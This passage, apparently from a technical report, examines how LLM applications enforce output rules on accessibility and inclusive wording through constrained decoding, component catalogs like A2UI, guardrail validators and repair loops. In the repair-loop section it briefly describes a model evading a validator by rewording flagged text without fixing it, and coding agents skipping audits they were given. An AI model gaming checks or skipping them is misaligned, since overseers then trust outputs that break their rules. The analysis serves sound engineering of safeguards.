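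The two sides partly measured different things. Critics measured how often a model answers correctly when it can write freely. But an application that needs JSON can't use a correct answer in the wrong format, so the relevant comparison is between masking and simply instructing the model to use the format. Reddy and colleagues made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counting only correct answers in the required format. Masking did better than the instruction alone for five of six models. It raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 13.3% to 49.4%. It lowered the score of the largest model, with 14 billion, from 91.1% to 86.4%, probably because that model already followed the format well and had little to gain.

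In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the model alternates between free reasoning and constrained output. Reddy and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the format applies from the first token, as in the arguments of a tool call.

### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft. The program then adds the draft to the input and generates the final output under the mask. The guarantee stays the same, but a model that has just worked out its answer is more likely to choose valid tokens, so α rises. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an "answer" field. With the mask alone, it returned 27, the value of 2x − 1, but with a draft it returned 14, the correct value of x.

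Drafts raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%, averaged over six models and four benchmarks. The percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, also show where the losses come from.

| Model size (parameters) | No format | Format in the prompt only | Format in the prompt, with mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
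| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute the mask's effect to renormalization at steps with a low α, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Without a mask, a model can work through the problem before it writes any JSON. With one, it can't write out its working unless the schema has room for it. OpenAI's example of a math tutor provides that room in the field "steps", which comes before "final_answer", and the service generates fields in the order of the schema.

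Drafts didn't recover the whole loss either. The 1.5-billion-parameter model regained 23 of the 31 points it had lost, but the 14-billion-parameter model regained only 11 of 28. The extra generation also takes time, although a smaller model can do the second step. All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A current model that reasons at length before answering already produces something like a draft, as long as the mask applies only to its final answer.

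### Training for the grammar, and softer control

Another remedy is to train the model for the grammar it will have to follow. In GrammarRL, the model generates several outputs under the mask for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. One part of the score measures how likely the output is, given the input. The other measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output, which penalizes vague answers. The scores are the reward for reinforcement learning, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

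Tuccio and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It scored an average of 9.8 points higher than ordinary constrained decoding, which always took the most likely valid token. The largest gain was on translating English into written notation for signs, where the smallest model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 34.2 to 57.0. On two of the tasks, the trained models matched or outperformed beam search with less computation per output. But on recognizing names of people and places, the largest model scored 78.7 after training, while the untrained model scored 85.7 with beam search. Both parts of the score were necessary, because training on only one sometimes gave worse results than no training.

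Training suits a format that rarely changes, because each new grammar requires another round of training. The travel company could justify this for its results page, but hardly for a set of tools that changes every month.

Masking less often loses the guarantee that every output will satisfy the schema. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) tested a controller that first slightly adjusts the token scores, and uses masks or backtracking only when the output seems to be going wrong. This controller leaves the model freer inside text fields. With ambiguous prompts, the share of outputs that satisfied the schema at the first attempt rose from 56.7% to 76.7%, so nearly a quarter still failed.

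### Checking types and names during generation

An ordinary grammar can require a variable name at some point in a program, but it can't require that the variable exists. Extended parsers can enforce both rules. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes a system that records every variable in the program so far, with its type and where in the program it is available. If the next item must be text, the mask permits a quoted string, the name of an available text variable or a function that returns text. Where the program could continue in several ways, a separate parser follows each one until the next piece of code rules it out.

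They built this for sLua, a simplified, strictly typed version of the programming language Lua, and used it to generate new rules for a video game while still allowing any correct program. By further restricting the language and the functions a script may call, they could also guarantee that the scripts finish and run without errors. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

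*Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) applies a similar idea to MLIR, a family of formats that compilers use internally. Its decoder combines a parser with a table of the names defined so far. The paper shows that the decoder can produce all programs that pass a separate check of those names, and no others.

The same approach could cover more of the travel company's rules. A decoder could require each form label to refer to a field that exists. Once the output has set a navy background, the mask could also allow only text colors with a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 against it, because a program can tell whether any acceptable color code begins with the characters generated so far. This check wouldn't help if the browser later placed a photograph behind the text.

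Constrained decoding suits the rule on job titles less well. A mask can block the word "stewardess" however the model splits it into tokens, but not phrasing such as "the girls will bring your drinks". It also stops the model from writing the correct title when a user asks about the 1965 film. The model may then substitute a title that doesn't exist, and the application receives no sign of the error, whereas a filter would report the rejected output.

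Constrained decoding cannot guarantee that an image's text alternative is useful, because no known program can decide when a description serves its purpose. An ideal mask would allow "Photo of a plane" as a beginning, since the text could go on to describe the cabin and the exit row, but would block the closing quotation mark until the description was useful. If a second model judged this, the guarantee would cover only what that model accepts.

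### Output from someone else's model

Constrained decoding has to take place after the model computes its probabilities and before the next token is drawn. A company that runs an open model can do this itself, while one that uses a commercial service sends a schema and relies on the provider to apply the mask.

Neither arrangement constrains a model that an external tool runs on its own server. Anthropic offers "strict tool use", which guarantees that tool names and arguments match their schemas. The travel assistant could therefore never send the image server a request without a prompt. But the server's own generator produces the picture and any text alternative sent with it. Even if the server declares a schema for its results, the travel company can only check them after they arrive. The server can still return an empty text alternative, even if constrained decoding prevents the company's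 own model from writing one.

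## Building outputs only from approved parts

Constrained decoding limits what a model can write, but a program still has to turn that text into a page, and valid text can produce an unreadable page. Developers can limit this step too by building and testing a set of components, such as buttons, cards and date pickers. The model only chooses among these components and fills them in, and the application draws the page with its own code. *Portal UX Agent* (2025), which describes a system that builds interfaces from plain-language descriptions, calls this "bounded generation".

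Under this approach, a rule is capability-bound if the model cannot break it, whichever components it chooses and whatever it puts in them. The travel company's dozen color schemes were a small example.

### How this differs from constrained decoding

Suppose the travel assistant must answer with a JSON object containing a single text field, "html", and the application inserts that field's contents into the page. A mask can guarantee that every answer has this form. The page can still show gray text on a gray background, because the HTML inside the field can specify any color.

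Suppose there is no mask, but the application only has code for a flight card, a picture and a button. The model may still request a "BlinkingBanner" or write broken JSON, but the application can't display a banner. The traveler may then get an incomplete page or no page. Developers can use both methods, since a mask makes invalid messages less common and the set of components limits what a valid message can do.

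Tool calls offer a simple way to build such a system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes software from Vercel in which the developer ties each tool to a prebuilt component. For example, when the model calls a tool named show_weather, the server draws the weather component and fills it with the tool's result.

### The results page in A2UI

A2UI is an open format for interfaces of this kind. Google announced it in *Introducing A2UI* (December 2025), and the *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) defines the current version. An agent, which contains the model, sends messages to a renderer, the part of the application that draws the interface. Both use the same catalog, a file that lists the available components, their fields, and functions for tasks such as formatting a price. According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, the agent sends only component types and their properties, never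 HTML, style sheets or scripts.

The example in that guide happens to be a flight card. It requires a flight number, can also take a fare and some buttons, and may only appear inside a column or a list. Suppose the travel company combines this card with A2UI's basic catalog, which has 18 general components such as Text, Image and Button. For the traveler who wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo and see the exit row, the model might write:

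```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "updateComponents": {
    "surfaceId": "results",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column", "children": ["flight", "plan"]},
      {"id": "flight", "component": "FlightStatusCard", "flightNumber": "XY 123"},
      {"id": "plan", "component": "Image", "url": "plan.png"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The page then comes about as follows.

1. Before the model writes anything, the application puts the catalog and some examples of valid messages into its prompt.
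2. The model generates the message.
3. A program validates the message against the catalog. If the flight number is missing or the card is in the wrong place, the program can send the model an error that names the faulty field.
4. The renderer looks up each component and runs the company's code for it, which creates a web element in a browser or a native view on a phone.
5. Later messages can replace components or change the data they display.

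The message is data, so nothing in it runs as a program. If the interface needs logic, the agent names a function from the catalog. The renderer runs certain functions, such as the one that opens a web page, only after the user clicks or taps something.

An approved component can still be wrong. In A2UI's guide, the catalog describes the fare as an amount in the booking currency, but the sample code always adds a dollar sign. A fare of 180 euros would appear as $180.00 on every results page. The company could correct every page by fixing the component once, whereas a model that writes each page from scratch can make a different mistake each time.

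### What the company can test in advance

Before any traveler sees a component, the company can try it with a keyboard and a screen reader, and ask people with disabilities to use it. This secures some properties of the finished page but leaves others to the model:

| Part of the page | What the company can fix in advance | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Its role for screen readers, keyboard operation, size | Its wording and what it triggers |
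| Text color | Pairs of text and background colors | Nothing, if no field accepts a color |
| Image | Code that passes the text alternative to screen readers | The picture and the words |
| Form field | The link between label and field | The wording of the label |
| Order | That screen readers follow the order on screen | Whether that order makes sense |
| Language | The language the page declares | The language of the text |

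Components that work separately can also cause problems when combined. Suppose a results page has ten flight cards, each with a button labeled "Book". Someone who uses a screen reader to list the buttons hears "Book" ten times. If someone at the company anticipates this, they can prevent it by having the card's code include the flight in the button's name, as in "Book flight XY 123".

Google Cloud documents a larger catalog, based on Google's Material design, whose dialog has a setting that stops users from closing it with the Escape key or a click outside. If the model turns this setting on and omits a close button, the traveler may be stuck. Testing the dialog with a close button inside would not reveal the problem. There are too many combinations to test them all, because 18 components can fill ten places on a page in 18^10 ways, or about 3.6 trillion.

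### Whether the colors are really fixed

Contrast is where a catalog could help most. Low contrast was the most common fault on the websites that Huq and colleagues tested, and fixed color pairs could have prevented much of it. But the catalog must give the model no other way to set a color, and several published examples do:

- The sample catalog in A2UI's specification has a text color field that accepts any color code, including #777777, the gray that narrowly fails on white.
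- An older guide from A2UI shows how to define a first component, a banner, and gives it a field for the background color.
- In the Material catalog, nearly every component has a "style" field for formatting instructions of the model's choice.

The company can leave such fields out of its own catalog. It also has to approve colors in pairs, because white text on pale gray would fail even if both colors belong to its design.

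Using only approved components still doesn't control what appears inside pictures. The Image component displays whatever is at the address it receives, so a cabin plan from the image generator can contain pale row numbers that no color scheme can change.

### Optional accessibility attributes

Any A2UI component can carry a label and a description for screen readers, but both are optional. Catalogs differ in what they require for particular components. The table compares version 0.10 of A2UI's basic catalog with the Material catalog.

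| Component | Basic catalog, version 0.10 | Material catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Text alternative optional | Text alternative optional |
| Text field | Label required | Label optional |
| Checkbox | Label required | Label optional |
| Button with only an icon | Label optional | Label required |

The message above is valid under these rules even though the cabin plan has no text alternative. A blind traveler who asked for the exit row would get a page that passes validation but doesn't give them the answer.

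A2UI's specification requires the renderer to pass any accessibility attributes on to the browser or phone and to derive sensible defaults from visible text. This works for a button with the text "Book", but an image supplied with only an address has no visible text, and its file name is a poor substitute. Craft CMS, a content management system, does not use an image's title as a fallback because titles often come from file names like "IMG_4567.jpg".

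The optional attributes can also do harm. One of them, "hidden", lets the agent hide a booking button from screen readers while the button stays visible on the screen. An explicit label also replaces the visible text for screen readers. In the specification's example, a button shows "Submit" but has the label "Send Form", and screen readers must announce "Send Form". This would break WCAG criterion 2.5.3 and, like the buttons that coding agents relabeled, could stop voice control from working. Every component in the format has these attributes, so the travel company can't remove them from its catalog. It would need another check that rejects labels without the visible words.

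### What making text alternatives required would achieve

The company could change its catalog so that every image must have a description. The message above would then fail validation, and the model would have to supply the description.

This still wouldn't guarantee that any text reaches the traveler. A2UI lets a field contain a reference to data that arrives in a separate message, so the description could be `{"@path": "/plan/alt"}`. The field is present and the message is valid, but if the data never arrives, the renderer may treat the missing value as empty text. So the company has to check the final text as well as the message, and recheck the text whenever the data changes.

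Requiring a field also doesn't make the text in it useful. Deque University's *[role="img"] elements must have an alternative text*, which explains a rule in the checker axe-core, includes an image labeled "blah" among its examples of correct code. ALERTCalifornia's *forms and media*, a guide for the developers of a wildfire camera network, reports that a rule requiring text alternatives accepted "compass-icon" and "settings-video-icon".

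Requiring alt text can hide missing image descriptions. Craft CMS points out that generic text is also a barrier for screen reader users and is hard to find without a manual audit. If nobody has supplied a text alternative, Craft CMS omits the attribute so that automated tests can flag the image. A model forced to fill the field would write filler that those tests accept. The field should therefore be required only where the model has the information to fill it. For decorative images, Shopify's *Image* (2025) describes a component with a separate decorative mode.

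The travel company could do better by not letting the model write the text alternative. It could replace the general Image component with a CabinPlan component whose only field is a booking number. The renderer would look up the aircraft, draw the plan from the airline's seat data and generate the text alternative, such as "Exit rows: 12 and 13", from the same data. The model then couldn't write "photo of a plane", and the text couldn't contradict the picture. The result would be correct as long as the seat data are correct and the model picks the right booking. But the company would have to remove the Image component entirely, because the model could otherwise use it instead of CabinPlan. Travelers would then no longer see any picture that the company hadn't planned for.

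The rule on job titles is harder to build into the components. A crew component could offer a fixed list of titles, but "stewardess" can still appear in any component that accepts free text, and a travel site can hardly do without such components.

### Free HTML and MCP Apps

The travel company could instead let its model write the whole page, or use the MCP Apps extension, through which an outside server supplies a finished interface. The three options differ mainly in who writes the code and when:

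| | Free HTML | MCP Apps | Component catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the interface code | The model, for each request | The server's operator, in advance | The application's developer, in advance |
| What the travel company can review beforehand | Its instructions to the model | The server's template | Every component |
| Who controls the colors | The model | The server's operator | The developer, if no field accepts a color |
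| What varies between requests | Everything | The data and the state of the interface | Choice, order and content of components |

Under MCP Apps, the isolated frame around the airline's seat picker protects the travel company's page from the airline's code. According to Model Context Protocol, anything the seat picker does through the application goes through the same consent and audit steps as a direct tool call. These security measures don't add labels to unlabeled icons. If the company finds such icons when it reviews the template, it can reject the seat picker or ask the airline to fix it.

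With A2UI, the airline's agent would send the seat data and the names of components, and the travel company's own seat map would display the data. The company could keep using the Model Context Protocol, because that protocol's tool results can carry A2UI messages. Google writes that the interface then inherits the application's styling and accessibility features "perfectly". This is plausible for keyboard operation, but the interface can't inherit a text alternative that nobody has written. The airline's agent also has to support a component catalog that the travel company's renderer supports. Otherwise, the agent sends no interface.

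### The cost in flexibility

A catalog can display only what somebody has already built. *Macaron-V1* (2026), a report on an AI model and its software, describes such formats as verifiable and auditable but "capped by the catalog". In its alternative, UI4A, the model writes ordinary front-end code that imports ready-made components. In 48 internal test cases, this took about 672 tokens per interface, compared with 1,224 for raw HTML. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026) cautions that a comparison of this kind did not control for quality. UI4A's drawback for enforcing fixed rules is that the model can presumably write its own elements as well as use the tested components.

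Users may value what a catalog of approved parts excludes. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had a model build a custom interface for each prompt. When generation time was ignored, people overwhelmingly preferred these interfaces to a model's usual formatted text. Because the comparison was with text, it doesn't show how much users would lose if the model were limited to a good catalog.

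Some of the lost flexibility could have helped disabled users. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) draws on six studies with blind, low-vision and older people who use online marketplaces where individuals sell to each other. Sellers upload blurry photos and omit sizes, and page structure varies between listings. The paper argues that a model can rebuild such a page for a particular user, removing barriers that no designer could anticipate. A travel site that displays hotels' own photos and descriptions has a similar problem. A catalog could include special components only for needs that somebody has foreseen.

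Models must also be able to use the catalog. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* cites a test in which untrained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters produced valid A2UI for only 3% and 62% of requests, respectively. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model came close to the quality of a leading model at a fraction of the cost. An invalid message leaves the traveler without a page, even though it doesn't break the rule on contrast.

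Valid messages can fail as well. *GameUIAgent* (2026) tested a system that designs video game interfaces as JSON, using models that are now old. DeepSeek V3 produced valid JSON in 98% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 88% and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. A model that rated the pictures gave the Gemini and GPT designs almost the same score (6.4 and 6.7 out of 10), so validity and visual quality were largely unrelated. Some valid designs appeared as blank frames because their elements had no area or couldn't be told apart from the background. A catalog with fixed sizes and color pairs would prevent both faults, but game designers probably want to choose sizes and colors themselves.

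These measurements cover validity, cost and preference. No study yet seems to have directly compared how disabled people use the same pages when built from a catalog and when written as free HTML.

### Templates that adapt to the user

Model-driven development is meant to recover some flexibility while keeping tested parts. The "model" here is a formal description of users, rules and interface elements, from which software builds the interface. Jerry, Moreno and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with a language model in *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface*. They start from templates that they say already conform to WCAG 2.2 and the European accessibility standard EN 301 549. A user profile then activates further rules. For someone with a cognitive disability, the system simplifies the text, divides instructions into steps and adds pictograms. For someone with a hearing impairment, it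 replaces sounds with visual signals and shows critical information in high contrast. Each rule has a link to the need and the standard behind it, so a reviewer can see why the system made a change.

In one example, a doctor's note tells a patient to take 400 mg of ibuprofen every eight hours unless it causes stomach discomfort. A language model rewrites the note in plain language, and automatic checks compare the result with the original for readability, meaning and facts. If a check fails, the system generates the text again or passes it to a person. The system places the approved text in a tested layout.

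The layout can guarantee large buttons and dark text on a light background, but it would display "Take ibuprofen every eight hours" just as clearly if its warning were missing. Only the text checks or a person could catch that omission. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) describes a closely related system that gives people a larger role. Medical or other experts, accessibility specialists and users review the output, and the system links each of their comments to the requirement and the part of the interface it concerns.

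Jerry and colleagues acknowledge that their system controls the language model through prompts, so its wording may vary despite the constraints. They had built a working prototype but had not yet tested it with users, so they had no results on whether patients understand the adapted instructions better than the doctor's note.

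## Validators, filters and repair loops

Even with a catalog of approved parts, a model still chooses the wording and pictures, so the developer has to check the output. A validator checks whether a finished output meets a rule. A filter also blocks, removes or replaces anything it flags as breaking the rule. Vendors sell both as guardrails. With either one, code can check a rule that was previously only stated in the prompt, although some of these checks themselves rely on a model, and any of them can be wrong.

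### Fixed code, classifiers and model judges

Fixed code tests conditions that somebody has written down. The accessibility checker axe-core and schema checks on tool results both work this way. The same output always gets the same verdict, and a developer can trace a wrong verdict to a line of code. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a guide to software that wraps validators around language models, includes a very simple validator that rejects any text containing either of two swear words.

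A trained classifier, such as the model that Sethi and colleagues trained on hospital notes, computes a score using weights learned from labeled examples. It can recognize violations that nobody listed, but it also learns the mistakes in its labels, and nobody can read the rule from its weights.

A model judge is a general language model that checks an output against a description of the rule. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails framework includes one, using a separate model call to decide whether an answer may go out. The developer can add a rule by writing a few sentences, and the judge can take context into account. But those sentences are a prompt-only rule for the judge, which may misapply them even though the program reliably carries out its verdict.

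### After a failed check

The effect of a check depends on what the program does next. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven responses to a failed check. The table applies them to the sentence "Our stewardesses will bring your drinks."

| Response | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|
| Log only | The traveler sees it unchanged, and the log records the failure |
| Raise an exception | The developer's own code decides |
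| Refrain | The traveler gets no output |
| Filter | The field containing it disappears, and the other fields stay |
| Fix | Code changes it, for example to "flight attendants" |
| Reask | The model writes a new one, with the validator's error message in its prompt |
| Fix, then reask | Code changes it and checks it again, and the model rewrites it only if that fails |

Other products offer fewer choices. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes blocking content and masking it by replacing the offending part with an identifier.

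None of the seven responses sends the output to a person, but the code that handles an exception can do so. Human review suits a hotel description that the travel company publishes once and shows for months, but it is too slow for a results page that a traveler is waiting for.

Automatic fixes need testing as well. The validator in Guardrails AI's guide deletes swear words, so "damn you!" becomes "you!". As printed, the code deletes the word before composing the error message, so the message would report that "you!" contains toxic language, although the guide says it quotes "damn you!". A model asked to correct the text would have to infer the fault from the list of banned words in the same message.

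### How NeMo Guardrails handles a verdict

In the current version of NeMo Guardrails, 0.24, every built-in check has to return one of three decisions, which NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* defines as allow, block and transform. For the travel assistant, the process could look like this:

1. The model generates a flight description.
2. The framework passes the text to a check.
3. The check reaches a decision. In one of NVIDIA's examples, it computes a safety score, blocks the text if the score is below 0.7, and records both numbers as evidence.
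4. A separate script decides what the user sees after a block, such as a standard refusal.
5. If the decision is "transform", the framework replaces the text before going on.

Earlier versions also accepted a plain true or false. For some checks "true" meant the text was safe, and for others it meant the text was unsafe, so the developer had to add a function that translated the answer. Getting this backwards would have let violations through and blocked everything else.

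NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list two more faults that version 0.24 corrects. The framework had counted replies from a safety model as passes when it couldn't parse them, and one of its services had reported a pass when the requested checks could not run. However good the check is, such false passes can occur if the system fails open, which means it delivers the output when a check breaks down, rather than failing closed and withholding it.

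A check can also stop working when the service hosting its model shuts down. Guardrails AI set August 6, 2026 as the shutdown date for its servers that ran some validators' models for customers. Those customers now have to run the models themselves or find another host. An application that fails open could lose such a check without any visible change.

NeMo Guardrails can run several model judges in a row, each with its own prompt, and stops when one blocks. This saves model calls, but in a repair loop the feedback would cover only one fault at a time, so the model might need a new round for each.

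The developer also has to check which text a filter covers. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a filter based on the model Granite Guardian that looks for social bias and profanity, among other things. The filter checks only what users type and therefore can't enforce a rule on inclusive wording in the assistant's replies. It also evaluates the whole conversation each time, so once it has flagged a message, every later message that includes this history fails too. A traveler who quotes an insult in a complaint might have to start a new chat.

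### Checking text while it streams

Many applications show text while the model is still writing it. With the default settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo Guardrails collects 200 tokens and sends them to the user before checking them. If a banned word such as "stewardesses" is token 380, the user has already seen tokens 201 to 400 when the check fails, and the answer stops with an error.

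The developer can instead check each group of 200 tokens before sending it. The traveler then never sees the group that fails, but the answer still breaks off after token 200. Smaller groups reach the user sooner but require more checks.

Streaming also rules out most of the gentler responses to a failure. NeMo Guardrails doesn't apply replacements to streamed output, and Guardrails AI lists only logging and exceptions as compatible with streaming.

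The check also receives less context, at most 200 new tokens and the last 50 from the previous group. If the assistant introduces a guest's complaint letter and the insult follows 300 tokens later, the check can't identify the insult as part of a quotation.

For a web page, the part a check is missing usually comes later in the page. A form label may refer to a field that the model hasn't written yet, so the check would raise a false alarm. Ten buttons labeled "Book" are a problem only because they share a label, and the check would overlook them until the end. The travel company can stream its chat replies if it accepts these limits, but it should hold back the results page until the whole page has passed its checks.

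### How many violations get through

Suppose the travel assistant breaks the rule on job titles in 20% of its outputs. The validator wrongly accepts 40% of these violations and wrongly rejects 5% of the compliant outputs. (All three rates are made up.) Out of 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Meet the rule | 760 | 40 | 800 |
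| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 accepted outputs, 80 break the rule, or about 9.5%. In general, if v is the share of outputs that break the rule, m the false-pass rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of violations among accepted outputs is

v × m / (v × m + (1 − v) × (1 − f)).

The program could now retry each rejected request with the same prompt. If the attempts are independent, the 160 new outputs contain violations at the same rate as before, and the validator errs at the same rates. It accepts about 13 bad outputs and 122 good ones, so 9.5% of the accepted outputs are again bad. More retries don't change that share, but they do get more travelers an answer. After three attempts, only about four requests in 1,000 still have none.

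In practice, retries can even raise the share of accepted outputs that break a rule, because some requests cause more violations than others. Suppose half of all requests never lead to a violation and the other half do so 40% of the time. Without retries, 9.5% of the accepted outputs still break a rule. If the program retries until every request has an accepted output, the figure rises to 11%. Retrying replaces the answers the validator discarded, so more of the accepted outputs come from the requests that cause violations.

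To get the share down to 1%, the validator would have to accept less than 4% of violations instead of 40%. A weak validator is much more useful when the model rarely breaks the rule, so the company could instead keep the validator and reduce the assistant's violation rate from 20% to about 2.3%, for instance with better instructions.

### Setting the threshold of a filter

A classifier returns a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the filter rejects an output. A stricter threshold lets fewer violations through but rejects more good outputs. The table shows three settings for one filter, again with made-up error rates and a violation rate of 20%.

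| Setting | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | Violations among accepted outputs | Outputs rejected | Good outputs among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 25% | 3.2% | 38% | 53% |
| Medium | 40% | 5% | 9.5% | 16% | 25% |
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 12% |

Which setting is best depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a particular output breaks the rule, V the cost of a false pass and F the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the output costs p × V on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × F. The filter should therefore reject the output if

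p > F / (F + V).

The threshold is 0.1 if a false pass is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if both are equally bad.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the rejected output. If the model writes another sentence, the false alarm costs a fraction of a cent, so the travel company can use a strict filter. If the program blocks a guest's complaint letter, the guest can't report the insult. The same rule may therefore need a different threshold in each case.

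This formula requires a score that is a probability, and many scores aren't. The 0.7 in NVIDIA's example has no fixed meaning, and neither does a sensitivity setting like the one IBM offers, so the company has to run the filter on outputs that people have labeled and count missed violations and false alarms at several thresholds. It should repeat the test when the violation rate changes. If the assistant broke the rule in only 1% of outputs, 0.4% of the outputs accepted at the medium setting would still be violations, but 89% of the rejections would be false alarms.

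### What a repair loop can change

In a repair loop, the model receives the failed output and the validator's report. The new attempt is no longer independent of the old one, so the 9.5% in the example can rise or fall.

If the model uses the report to correct all 120 violations that the validator caught, and the 40 good outputs stay good, 80 of the 1,000 outputs (8%) still break the rule, which is barely better than before. Repair can't lower this rate further because the 80 false passes never enter the loop.

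At the other extreme, the model may change only what the validator flags. If the validator rejects "stewardesses", the model could write "the girls will bring your drinks", which contains no banned word. If this happened with all 120 violations, the company would deliver 200 bad outputs in 1,000, as many as with no validator. The model needs no training to do this, since the validator's report contains the condition it has to satisfy. A pass after a repair is therefore weaker evidence that the output is good than a pass at the first attempt.

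It also matters whether the agent or a separate program starts the check. Deque's *Axe MCP Server* gives coding agents the company's accessibility checker as a tool. An agent can then test and correct its own pages, but it has to decide to call the tool, and agents with a Skill for auditing often skipped the audit. A program that runs the checker after every attempt doesn't depend on that decision.

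### Four repair studies

Studies of accessibility repair have tested whether the validator's report helps. Their results differ, partly because the reports vary and partly because some studies use the same checker for both repair and scoring.

| Study | Model | What guided the repair | What measured the result | Without → with further feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AccessGuru, 2025 | GPT-4 | Its own detector | The same detector | Violation score down by 72% → 84% |
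| FeedA11y, 2025 | GPT-4o | Rules of one checker | A different checker | Rate of faulty elements: 0.347 → 0.292 (AChecker), 0.105 → 0.112 (QualWeb) |
| Repair and cost, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | axe-core and two structural checks | axe-core | Files fully fixed: 25.7% → 23.7% |
| A11YRepair, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | IBM's checker | The same checker, then people | Violations solved: 75.4% → 87.5% |

*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) combined axe-core with a model that looks for labels and descriptions that are present but useless. For each fault, a second model received the faulty code, the relevant guideline and details such as the colors involved, and wrote a correction. The detector then gave the correction a violation score of 1 to 5 for each remaining fault, depending on severity, or 0 if none remained. If the score was above 0, the model got feedback and one more attempt.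 The program kept the version with the lowest score, which could be the original.

GPT-4 fully corrected 204 of 250 faults this way, and 184 without the second attempt. The second attempt helped the weaker Mistral-7B more, raising its total from 162 to 200. Both models are long outdated, so these rates don't describe current models. The detector that guided these repairs also scored them. But two people judged the corrections for another 55 faults, all useless labels and descriptions, and accepted 53.

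Fathallah and colleagues also found that some simpler prompts removed faults but damaged the page. A model given code with sixteen elements might drop the faulty ones and return nine. Other corrections achieved good contrast by turning everything black and white. AccessGuru avoided both problems, but it only corrected separate pieces of code and didn't put them back together into a page, where conflicts between corrections would show. It also couldn't supply missing facts, such as the contents of a file behind a link that read "Click here".

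The FeedA11y study, *Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025), used one accessibility checker to guide repairs and another to measure the result. Two models recreated the interfaces of ten real web projects. Another model reported the faults, based on the rules of either QualWeb or IBM's AChecker, and the model that had written the code corrected it in up to three rounds. The researchers then measured the result with the other checker.

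With GPT-4o, the share of faulty elements fell clearly on AChecker but rose slightly on QualWeb, from 0.105 to 0.112, as faults in link titles and lists of links became more common. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the lack of improvement on QualWeb contradicts Suh and colleagues' conclusion that their method consistently beats every prompting technique. Specific feedback did work better than a general request to comply with WCAG, which raised GPT-4o's share of faulty elements on AChecker from 0.347 to 0.386. These models are also now outdated.

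### When retries cost more and fix nothing

*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) compared a single repair attempt with a loop of up to three attempts on 308 faulty web pages. A repair passed if axe-core found fewer violations than before, the HTML was valid and the page's structure was largely unchanged.

The loop made almost no difference. With either method, 80.2% of the pages improved, and the average number of violations fell from about 4 to 1.7. Only about a quarter of the pages had no detected violations afterward. Roughly 30% of all pages changed in structure, which can disturb the layout.

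The first attempt passed on 67% of the pages, the second on another 2%, and the remaining 31% failed all three attempts. The 196 extra model calls therefore fixed about six pages and raised the total cost from $4.92 to $7.50. Each fixed page cost about 43 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for a normal attempt.

Some repairs also added faults. The model gave several elements the same identifier, hid containers from screen readers even though they held buttons that people could still reach by keyboard, and marked ordinary buttons as options in a group that didn't exist. On one news page, violations related to roles and page structure rose from 11 to 15. Oyelayo and colleagues explain that the model corrects single elements well but does not reliably follow rules that apply to the whole document.

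They also suspect that their program's feedback was too general, and that naming the exact element might have helped more. *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a system that first groups violations with a common cause and finds the responsible source files. On ten projects with 2,622 reported violations, three rounds of checker feedback raised the share solved from 75.4% to 87.5%. Newly introduced violations fell from 171 to 55, while the cost rose from $34 to $60.

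Grouping matters because separate repairs can conflict. In one reported example, a model corrected two icons by adding a title to each drawing and a third by adding a label in the shared component. The names no longer matched, which created two new violations affecting people who use voice control.

Huang and colleagues then inspected the results by hand and found almost the same success rate, 88.6%. They counted only 2,433 real violations at the start, which implies that about 7% of the checker's reports were false alarms. They also found six regressions that the checker had missed. Five were contrast repairs that made text easier to read but erased a color difference that carried meaning, such as whether a menu item was selected.

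These two studies differ in their models, pages and checkers, so they don't prove that precise reports caused the difference in results. But they show that developers can't assume a repair loop is worthwhile. With little effort, developers can compare the loop with a single attempt on their own pages.

### How reliable model judges are

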